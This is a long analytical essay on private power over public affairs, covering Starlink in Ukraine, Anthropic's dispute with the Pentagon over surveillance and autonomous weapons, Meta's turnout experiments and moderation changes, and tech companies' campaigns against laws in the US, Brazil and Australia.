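At first, SpaceX provided much of the service without a contract specifying who controlled where it worked. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that SpaceX had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using it to control drones. That June the Pentagon agreed to buy Starlink service for Ukraine. According to The New York Times, the deal let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine 400 to 500 new terminals would work. For those terminals, the Pentagon now made the decision that Musk had made in 2022, but Ukraine had tens of thousands of others.

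Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and then promised never to do so. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked all others in the country, which cut off many Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. The list gave Ukraine a say in who could connect, but Ukraine still depends on SpaceX to run the network because Eutelsat, the main European alternative, has far fewer terminals there.

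### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

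In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he considered current AI too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be essential, and offered to help make them more reliable.

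Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) asks why the company needed these exceptions. It argues that mass surveillance is already illegal, and that autonomous weapons would currently protect civilians so badly that using them would probably violate international law. A contract for "any lawful purpose" would then exclude both. Amodei argued that the law still permits too much surveillance. An explicit ban also leaves less room for interpretation by the department's own lawyers, who would usually decide what was lawful, often in secret.

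### The government's response

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. He refused and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

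More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military six months to make the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

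The department's written case relied heavily on the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Judge Rita Lin found that the company could do neither. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. It delivers a finished model, which the department and its cloud providers test, and afterwards it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

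The department had a better argument from the negotiations. According to a declaration by Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that they expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but to an officer in the middle of an operation, it would look a lot like asking a company for permission.

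### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI agreed to provide models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood at signing, so the department cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its policy.

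The original wording on surveillance was weak because it banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On March 2, after much criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. The change addresses Amodei's main example. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

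OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract terms to limit military use of its models. The models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls and can update, and its own engineers monitor their use. OpenAI says that keeping the models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device itself, but a weapon with a good connection could in principle use a model in the cloud. The arrangement also gives OpenAI more power to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic had. Because the Pentagon accepted this, it seems to have cared more about establishing that suppliers must accept all lawful uses than about the risk that a supplier might switch off its model during an operation.

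### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it, and cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here." She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. Her ruling blocked Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company.

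Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. A model can refuse an instruction without anyone at Anthropic sabotaging it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had also stressed how unpredictable AI models are at the hearing in May. But every company's models are unpredictable. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

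On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, but the wider bans are not in force. The administration has been inconsistent. By April 2026, the NSA and NASA were reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation with Amodei.

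### What each side could do to the other

Musk could affect a battle immediately, and Ukraine could do little about it because it had no comparable service and no authority over an American company. The US government could have intervened, and partly did with its 2023 contract. Anthropic had much less power over its customer. It could not stop the military from breaking the contract and might never have learned of a breach. The government could also threaten most of Anthropic's business with the state and with military contractors. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

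That potential loss suggests that Amodei acted from conviction. The refusal also helped Anthropic's business. It brought favorable publicity, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations, but Amodei could not have counted on the publicity to make up for losses on that scale.

Amodei was also more open about his limits than Musk. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's terms before it signed and could plan around them, while Ukrainian forces apparently learned where Starlink's limits were only when their drones stopped responding.

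### A limit on the state or a private veto

In one view, a company that refuses such requests is a legitimate check on state power. This view extends the "many hands" argument in Anthropic's constitution from soldiers to companies. Companies don't have to sell a government every product for every purpose, and Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language. The case is strongest for domestic surveillance, because the government would be watching the voters who are supposed to control it. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

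Critics of such limits argue that elected governments should decide how to fight wars and that unelected executives should not overrule them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This objection is stronger against Musk, who decided alone and could enforce his decision. When the press published extracts from Isaacson's book, the Ukrainian presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak said that civilians had died because Musk's refusal let Russian ships keep firing missiles at Ukrainian cities.

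Both views depend on how easily the government can find another supplier. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours, though it allowed six months to remove Claude from its systems. If the government can replace a company that quickly, the company hardly has a veto, and its refusal does little to limit what the government can do. Anthropic's two bans would constrain the Pentagon much more if every leading AI company insisted on them, or if Anthropic's models were so much better than others that the military could not do without them. In the second case, Amodei would have something like the power Musk had over Ukraine.

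## Mark Zuckerberg and Meta: turnout, election grants and moderation

Mark Zuckerberg controls Facebook and Instagram, two of the largest social networks. Users of a social network usually cannot tell what its owner has done to their feeds, and some of the biggest experiments ever run on voters took place on these two.

### The 2010 turnout experiment

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on every adult American user who opened the site. About 60 million people saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, linked to local polling places and included an "I Voted" button. The message also showed pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

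*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) checked 6.3 million of these users against public voting records. The message with friends' pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, and the message without them had no measurable effect. Each close friend who saw the pictures also made a user about 0.22 points more likely to vote. Users had about ten close friends on average, defined as the people they interacted with most on Facebook. The researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 additional votes, 60,000 directly and 280,000 through friends.

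These numbers are uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points and the effect through friends was barely statistically significant. But Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election with similar results. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found a direct effect of 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44) and estimated 270,000 additional votes. Both vote totals may be too low because they exclude any effect on people the researchers couldn't match to a voting record.

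A conversation with a canvasser raises turnout by about 2.5 percentage points, at least six times Facebook's effect per person. But canvassers need months to reach a few million people, while Facebook can reach tens of millions in a day at almost no cost. Even a small effect on turnout could matter in an election as close as that of 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

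A reminder to vote that every user sees helps one party only if the platform's users lean that way, but one shown only to that party's supporters could help it much more. If Facebook showed the reminder to two million of them in a closely divided state, the direct effect would be 7,800 extra votes at the 2010 rate (2,000,000 × 0.0039) or 4,800 at the 2012 rate. Their friends would add more votes, though some of those would go to the other side. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by fewer than 12,000 votes. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain described this danger in 2014 and called it "digital gerrymandering".

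Selective reminders would be hard to detect because users see only their own feeds, and a reminder to vote looks like a public service. The 613,000 people who saw no message in 2010 had no reason to think they were missing one. To detect selective reminders, outsiders would have to record the feeds of many people whose politics they knew, all on the same day.

No public evidence shows that Facebook has ever used party to choose which users to remind to vote. In both experiments, it chose them at random. The lack of evidence is somewhat reassuring, because engineers would have to build such a scheme, it would leave records, and the company's employees often leak information. Frances Haugen, a former employee, copied thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021, and no such scheme came to light.

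### Grants to election offices

In the fall of 2020 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, helped pay for running the election. They announced $300 million in donations on September 1 and another $100 million on October 13, according to Ballotpedia's *Center for Tech and Civic Life's (CTCL) grants to election agencies, 2020*. Most of the money went to the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a Chicago nonprofit, which made grants to nearly 2,500 local election offices. Zuckerberg said the money was for voting equipment, protective gear and poll workers during the pandemic. Congress had provided about $400 million in emergency election funding, which many advocates thought was too little.

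The Center for Tech and Civic Life gave money to every eligible office that applied, but Democratic areas applied more often. *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?* (Lal and Thompson, 2024) found that about 65% of counties where Hillary Clinton had won three quarters of the vote in 2016 received a grant, compared with 30% of counties where Trump had won the same share. Democratic counties tended to be larger, and more of them had Democratic election officials, who were more likely to apply. In Louisiana, the attorney general threatened to sue local governments that applied.

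Republicans accused Zuckerberg of buying votes for Biden. A report he commissioned emphasized that more Republican than Democratic jurisdictions had received grants. Critics quoted in RealClearInvestigations' *Team Zuckerberg Masks the Heavily Pro-Democrat Tilt of 2020 Election Zuck Bucks* (2022) replied that Republican jurisdictions were much more likely to get less than $50,000, too little to change much. They also calculated that urban areas received more per person, so the number of voters there did not explain the whole difference in funding.

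Lal and Thompson tested whether the grants helped Biden. Since long before 2020, the Democratic share of the vote had been falling more slowly in counties that received grants than in those that didn't. To account for this, they weighted the counties without grants so that their combined past results followed the same path as those of the counties with grants, then compared the two groups in 2020. Their preferred estimate was that a grant raised the Democratic share by 0.03 percentage points, and they could rule out an effect above about 0.25 points. Cruder comparisons gave estimates of up to 0.36 points. They also found little effect on turnout.

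If the grants raised Biden's share of the vote by 0.25 points, they added half a point to his margin. That could have mattered in Georgia and Arizona, which he won by less than half a point. But Trump would also have needed Wisconsin even to tie in the Electoral College, and Biden won that state by about 0.6 points. A separate analysis of Wisconsin's towns and cities found no substantial effect. The grants therefore almost certainly did not decide the election.

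The study does not settle whether a billionaire should pay for elections. In The Washington Times (2022), Hayden Ludwig of the conservative Capital Research Center asked readers to imagine a right-wing billionaire giving $400 million in a way that favored Republican counties. Most Democrats would surely have objected. By 2024, 24 states had banned or limited private grants to election offices. A critic of the grants told the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) that Virginia's Senate had passed its restrictions unanimously. But Michigan's voters chose in 2022 to protect such grants in the state constitution.

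Zuckerberg gave up the program. In an August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, he wrote that he wanted to be neutral and not even appear to play a role (Pringle, 2024, *Zuckerberg blasts Biden administration for pressuring Meta to censor COVID content*). Meta has since become openly involved in elections by founding its own super PACs.

### Changes to the feed in 2020

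In the letter, Zuckerberg also admitted a mistake with the feed. Three weeks before the 2020 election, the New York Post published allegations of corruption involving Biden's family. The FBI had warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation on that subject, so Facebook reduced the story's reach while it waited for fact-checkers. A Facebook spokesman announced the restriction the same day. Zuckerberg later wrote that "we shouldn't have demoted the story". Nobody has measured how many people missed the story or whether it would have changed any votes.

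Facebook intervened more broadly after the vote, when Trump was claiming fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) counted 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Facebook made to its feed algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about the election. Using data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views fell by about 24% around this time. Other events may have contributed, but the drop suggests that the company can quickly change what a whole country reads. The purpose was defensible, but the public still doesn't know when Facebook made most of the changes or what each one did.

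The changes also affected a major study of Facebook's influence. Meta had agreed to work with outside academics on a set of experiments during the election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. They spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change. In the same project, reducing reshared posts or posts from like-minded people had no effect on attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

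Bagchi and colleagues object that Facebook made the break-glass changes in the middle of the experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23, and that the published study did not mention them. Guess and colleagues had reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the break-glass changes account for the whole 24% drop, and the two measures are comparable, the usual algorithm would have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed (0.59 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough because the changes did not cover the whole experiment. But readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's usual algorithm protected people from misinformation better than it did.

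Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its academic partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The journal decided no correction was necessary. Guess and colleagues had cautioned that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

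The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, so the finding on attitudes still holds, but it shows only that a few months without an unusually cautious version of the algorithm changed little. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect, though switching it on did. Researchers can also work without depending on the company, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the experiment that reduced hostile posts in X feeds.

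### Trump's suspension and the settlement

On January 6, 2021, Trump posted a video telling his supporters who were rioting inside the Capitol to go home. In it he also repeated that the election had been stolen and told them, "We love you." Facebook removed the video and a later post and blocked him for 24 hours, then extended the block indefinitely the next day. Zuckerberg wrote that Trump intended to "undermine the peaceful and lawful transition of power" (Ohio State's Moritz College of Law, 2025). Trump had at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram.

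Facebook then referred the decision to the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its moderation. The board's rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. In *Former President Trump's suspension*, published that May, the board agreed that Trump's posts had broken the rules against praising violence and that the danger justified suspending him. But it found no basis in Facebook's rules for an indefinite suspension. It accused the company of imposing a "vague, standardless penalty" and leaving the board to resolve the case, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and let Trump back in early 2023.

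The board restrained Facebook by making it justify and limit its action against a powerful politician. But Zuckerberg had accepted this restraint voluntarily, and the board could not rule on company policy.

Trump sued Meta in 2021, arguing that Facebook had suspended him at the behest of elected officials, violating his right to free speech. *Meta agrees to pay Trump $25 million to settle lawsuit over Facebook* (Allyn, 2025) reports that Meta's lawyers answered that the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. They had a strong case, because a federal judge had dismissed Trump's similar suit against Twitter in 2022. Yet nine days after Trump returned to office, Meta agreed to pay $25 million, including $22 million for his presidential library, without admitting wrongdoing. Trump signed the agreement in the Oval Office, according to the Benton Institute's *Meta to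 Pay $25 Million to Settle 2021 Trump Lawsuit*.

In 2024, Meta earned that much profit in less than four hours, so settling was a cheap way to end a quarrel with a president whose government was suing the company. Google, which also faced government antitrust cases, later paid $24.5 million to end Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube.

### The changes of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts, as X does. He said the fact-checkers had been politically biased and that Meta's automated filters removed too many harmless posts. Meta would now use the filters mainly for serious violations and act on most other violations only after users reported them. It also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, allowing users, for example, to call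 gay or transgender people mentally ill.

Meta normally takes months to make such changes and consults employees and outside groups. This time Zuckerberg worked in secret for about six weeks with no more than a dozen advisers, after visiting Trump at Mar-a-Lago. Isaac, Frenkel and Conger report in *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s Sprint to Remake Meta for the Trump Era* that most of Meta's 72,000 employees found out when the public did. Some protested on internal message boards, and the head of a civil rights team left. Zuckerberg kept the changes despite this and the Oversight Board's later complaint that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

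The announcement was one of several gestures toward Trump. Meta promoted Joel Kaplan, a Republican, to head of global affairs, put Trump's friend Dana White on its board, and ended its diversity programs. Kaplan explained the new moderation policy on *Fox & Friends*, a program Trump watches. According to sources quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Meta had worked on most of these moves for months but announced them over nine days to impress Trump.

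Meta also gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, after giving nothing in 2017 or 2021. Amazon, Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple each gave the same amount. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the industry, reports in *Big Tech Embraces Trump* that technology companies and executives, not counting cryptocurrency firms, contributed $35 million of the record $239 million. Such gifts are legal, and the committee has to disclose its larger donors. The gifts came too late to help Trump win the election, so their main use was to gain goodwill.

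### Conviction or accommodation

Zuckerberg had held some of these views for years. In a 2019 speech at Georgetown University, he defended free expression and Facebook's refusal to fact-check politicians' advertisements. In his letter to Jordan, sent more than two months before the 2024 election, he said he regretted giving way when the Biden administration pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19. His complaint about mistaken removals also had some basis. In its first report after the changes, Meta said it was making about half as many such mistakes in the United States, but that bullying and violent content had become slightly more common.

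The timing is harder to explain by conviction. Zuckerberg could have made these changes in any earlier year, since nobody at Meta could overrule him. He made them after Trump won the election and three months before the government was due to try Meta for illegal monopoly. Trump had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg for life if he interfered in the election. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that when reporters asked Trump whether his threats had caused the changes, he said "probably".

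On February 3, 2025, Zuckerberg texted Musk, who was then leading DOGE's cuts, to praise its progress and offer help. He wrote that his teams were "on alert" to take down posts that threatened DOGE's staff or published their personal details. Most platforms forbid such posts anyway, but volunteering this help to a government official is hard to reconcile with his campaign against official influence over moderation. After a request from the Justice Department, Meta also removed a Facebook page that people in Chicago used to track immigration agents.

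More than a dozen current and former Meta employees, executives and advisers told Isaac and colleagues that the changes served both purposes, which is the most likely explanation. Zuckerberg chose policies that matched his beliefs, and he chose them that winter because Trump had won. His own account of the Biden years also suggests that he gives way to governments, because he says he went along with pressure he thought was wrong.

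Despite Zuckerberg's concessions, the Trump administration took the antitrust case, Meta's main legal problem, to trial in April 2025. A judge ruled in Meta's favor that November.

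## Companies that turned their products against legislation

Meta gave way to the US government over moderation but has been much less accommodating to smaller governments. When Australia and Canada tried to make it pay publishers for news, it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in those countries. Other companies have used their websites and apps to turn users against a bill. Both methods have defeated or weakened laws, but they have also sometimes provoked tougher ones.

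### The protest against SOPA

Later campaigns followed the model of a January 2012 protest against two bills in the US Congress, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the Protect IP Act (PIPA). The bills would have let courts order search engines, payment companies and advertisers to cut off foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Google said that Congress was right to go after pirates but that the bills were "the wrong way to do it", according to the Pew Research Center.

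On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles with a black page for 24 hours, and Google covered its logo and linked to a petition. People viewed Wikipedia's protest page 162 million times, and more than 8 million American readers used it to look up how to contact their members of Congress. Ars Technica (2012) reported that Google's petition drew 7 million signatures. By the organizers' count, published by Intellectual Property Watch (2012), the number of senators opposing PIPA had risen from five at the start of the year to at least 36, including at least five former cosponsors, and 41 senators can block a bill. Two days after the protest, backers in both chambers shelved PIPA and its House counterpart, and Congress never passed either.

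Chris Dodd, a former senator who ran the film industry's lobby group, called the blackout an "abuse of power". But Wikipedia, a nonprofit project, took part because its volunteer editors had debated the blackout and voted for it, not because an executive ordered it. The blackout also had more support than a single company with an obvious financial interest could count on: the White House had criticized parts of the bills four days earlier, and the organizers counted more than 115,000 participating websites.

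### Proposition 22

Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies had a stake in a California law that took effect in January 2020. The law presumed that workers were employees unless the company could prove three things, including that they did work outside its usual business. Uber would have struggled to argue that driving passengers was outside its usual business. Employees are entitled to overtime pay, sick leave and unemployment insurance, which the companies did not provide to drivers.

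In August 2020 a California judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both said they would have to suspend service in the state, and Lyft announced that it would stop at midnight on August 20. An appeals court put the order on hold that day. The companies had already placed Proposition 22 on the November ballot. It would let them keep drivers as contractors but give drivers new benefits, including guaranteed earnings of 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on trips, a healthcare stipend for those who drove enough, and a way to appeal removal from the app.

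The companies campaigned through their apps as well as on television. Before ordering a ride, Uber's passengers in California had to click through a message that prices could rise by 25% to 100% if Prop 22 failed, and that their area might lose reliable service, according to VICE. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that passengers also saw pop-ups claiming that drivers supported the measure. Drivers saw a box headed "Prop 22 is progress" with two buttons, "Yes on Prop 22" and "OK", and had to press one to continue. The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology companies, collected screenshots of similar messages that Uber, Lyft and Postmates had sent drivers at work. DoorDash made drivers deliver food in "Yes on 22" bags, according to Engadget's *California Uber drivers sue company over Prop 22 app notifications*.

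A group of drivers sued Uber that October for illegal political coercion. The company had warned them that it would cut 70% of drivers if the measure failed, but they argued that the cuts would be Uber's choice, not a legal requirement, according to Law360's *Uber Drivers Say Pressure To Back Prop. 22 Violates The Law*. Hector Castellanos, one of the drivers, said in a statement published by Legal Aid at Work that Uber's constant questions "make us feel like we have to say 'yes'". Uber called the lawsuit absurd. The judge refused to stop the messages, finding no evidence that Uber had punished any driver for withholding support. He also thought an order would violate the company's right to free speech, according to TechYes (2020).

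The companies spent about $205 million supporting Proposition 22, then a record for a California ballot measure, while the opponents, mostly labor unions, spent about $20 million. The measure passed with 58.6% of the vote, and the companies spent about $21 for each vote in favor.

Nobody can say how much the messages in the apps contributed, because the same voters also saw the companies' television advertisements. Polls by the University of California, Berkeley, found 39% in favor and 36% against in September, then 46% and 42% in late October. Unless the last poll was off, nearly all of the remaining 12% must have voted yes to produce the final result. This late surge is consistent with an effective campaign, but it is unlikely that the apps alone decided the vote, because the measure won by 2.9 million votes. About 1.5 million supporters, or one in seven, would have had to vote the other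 way to defeat it.

Castellanos and a union then challenged the measure itself. A judge struck it down in August 2021, mainly because it limited the legislature's constitutional power over workers' compensation. An appeals court largely reversed that ruling in 2023, and California's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. The legislature can't easily undo it, because amending Proposition 22 requires a seven-eighths majority. In April 2026, Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group, sued Uber, alleging that it never created the appeals system the measure promised. The group argues that Uber has therefore lost the right to treat its drivers as contractors, CalMatters (2026) reports.

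Uber and Lyft had lost a similar vote in Austin, Texas, in 2016, when they tried to overturn the city's requirement to fingerprint drivers. They spent more than $8 million, many times what their opponents spent, and messaged users repeatedly, but 56% of voters sided with the city. Some of the difference from California may be due to the stakes for passengers. Fingerprinting drivers would have affected passengers little, whereas Californians had just come within hours of losing both services and had read that fares might double. Uber and Lyft left Austin after the vote and returned a year later, when the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules.

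### Google and Telegram in Brazil

In 2023 Brazil's Congress was considering a bill on disinformation that would have made platforms liable for content they were paid to promote. On May 1, the day before a scheduled vote, Google warned on its Brazilian homepage that the bill would increase confusion about what was true and false. Millions of people saw the warning, according to *Brazil*, an account by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations. Google had also spent about $135,000 since late April on Facebook and Instagram advertisements against the bill, The Brazilian Report found. Google removed the warning after the government threatened heavy fines. The bill's supporters, who were short of votes, postponed the vote.

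A week later, the messaging service Telegram told all its Brazilian users that democracy was under attack and that the bill would "kill the modern internet". Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes, who later had X blocked in Brazil, ordered Telegram to delete the message or face suspension. Curto News' *Moraes orders Telegram to delete the message about the Fake News PL* reports that he also made Telegram send users a correction he had dictated, which called the original "flagrant and illicit disinformation" and an attempt to get users to coerce members of Congress. Telegram complied. Reuters' *Brazil Supreme Court justice orders investigation into Google, Telegram execs* (2023) reports that Moraes then ordered an investigation of the executives behind Google's and Telegram's campaigns, at the request of the speaker of the lower house.

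Telegram's message was alarmist, but predicting that a bill will damage free speech is an ordinary political argument, and the judge gave it some support by forcing the company to denounce its own opinion. The order did not save the bill, which never came to a vote. Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025) attributes the bill's failure to the companies' lobbying. But evangelical members of Congress and supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro also opposed it, and might have stopped it without the companies' help.

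The companies avoided the law only for a while. In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that platforms could be liable for illegal content their users post, and it confirmed the ruling a year later, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil* (2026).

### TikTok's calls to Congress

TikTok's appeal to its American users failed almost immediately. On March 5, 2024, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Two days later, as a committee prepared to vote on the bill, some users opened the app to a notice urging them to "stop a TikTok shutdown". According to CBS News, users who entered their zip code got a link that called their representative directly. TikTok claimed that the government was about to strip 170 million Americans of their constitutional right to free expression.

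Callers flooded congressional offices, some of which turned off their phones, according to Fortune (2024). Few callers seem to have been persuasive. Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* quotes a description of them as "teenagers and old people saying they spend their whole day on the app", although NBC News reports that TikTok said it had sent the notice only to adults. The committee approved the bill by 50 votes to none that afternoon. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) interpreted the unanimous vote as a sign of the committee members' anger. Six days later the full House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65. It became law in April and eventually led to a change of ownership.

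The bill had sponsors in both parties and would probably have passed the committee even without the calls. But the calls were an especially bad way to oppose it, because lawmakers feared that a company under Chinese influence could use the app to direct Americans' political behavior, and TikTok had just shown that it could get thousands of Americans to act within hours. The bill's sponsors said the calls proved their point.

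### Meta's news blackout in Australia

A company that opposes a law by withdrawing a service doesn't have to persuade its users, but it must be able to do without that service. Google and Facebook faced this constraint in early 2021, when Australia's parliament was about to pass a code that would make them bargain with publishers over payment for news. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers.

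In January, Google threatened to shut down its search engine in Australia. Microsoft quickly offered Bing as a replacement, and Google began signing deals with publishers. Facebook had less to lose, since news made up only about 4% of users' feeds. On February 18 it stopped Australians from viewing or sharing any news and blocked people everywhere from sharing Australian news.

The block also removed thousands of pages that had nothing to do with news, including those of health departments, fire services and charities, during a pandemic and the fire season. Facebook said it would restore any pages it had "inadvertently impacted", Fortune (2021) reported that day. Zuckerberg negotiated directly with Australia's treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, and on February 23 Facebook agreed to bring news back in return for changes to the code. The most important change required the government to consider a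 platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it. Facebook then signed deals with several large publishers, and the government never applied the code to any platform.

In May 2022 The Wall Street Journal published documents from whistleblowers who claimed that Facebook had made the block too broad on purpose, to gain leverage over parliament. The whistleblowers had filed complaints with the US Department of Justice, according to Gizmodo. Nicholls reports in *Whistleblowers allege Facebook news blackout was deliberate* that employees had proposed ways to restore the wrongly blocked pages, and that the company allegedly ignored them. Meta answered that the documents "clearly show that we intended to exempt Australian government Pages". It said that a technical error had prevented this and that it had apologized. Its full denial appears in B&T's *Facebook Accused By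 Whistleblowers Of Playing Hardball With Aussie Authorities*.

Both accounts could be partly true, because Facebook may have planned exemptions and then been slow to correct a mistake that helped it. The Journal also reported that Zuckerberg and other executives congratulated the team afterwards. Their messages show they were happy with the result, but not that they wanted to block fire services. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, Facebook's conduct was the most serious in any of these campaigns, because it knowingly kept emergency information from people to win a commercial dispute.

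Facebook's victory lasted about three years. According to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*, Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its Australian deals, saying that people did not come to Facebook for news. The government could have applied the code to Meta, but Meta could then have blocked news again. Ministers therefore designed a levy on large platforms' Australian advertising revenue that applies whether or not they carry news, and Parliament passed it in August 2026.

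Under Australia's news law, blocking news no longer saves a platform anything. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) puts the levy at 2.5% of a platform's Australian advertising revenue, although IBFD's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* gives the final rate as 2.75%. A platform can reduce the levy by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large publisher takes $1.50 off the levy, and each dollar paid to a smaller one takes off $2. At the 2.5% rate, a platform with A$1 billion in revenue would owe A$25 million, but could clear this with deals worth about A$16.7 million with large publishers or A$12.5 million with smaller ones. No single deal may cover more than a quarter of the levy.

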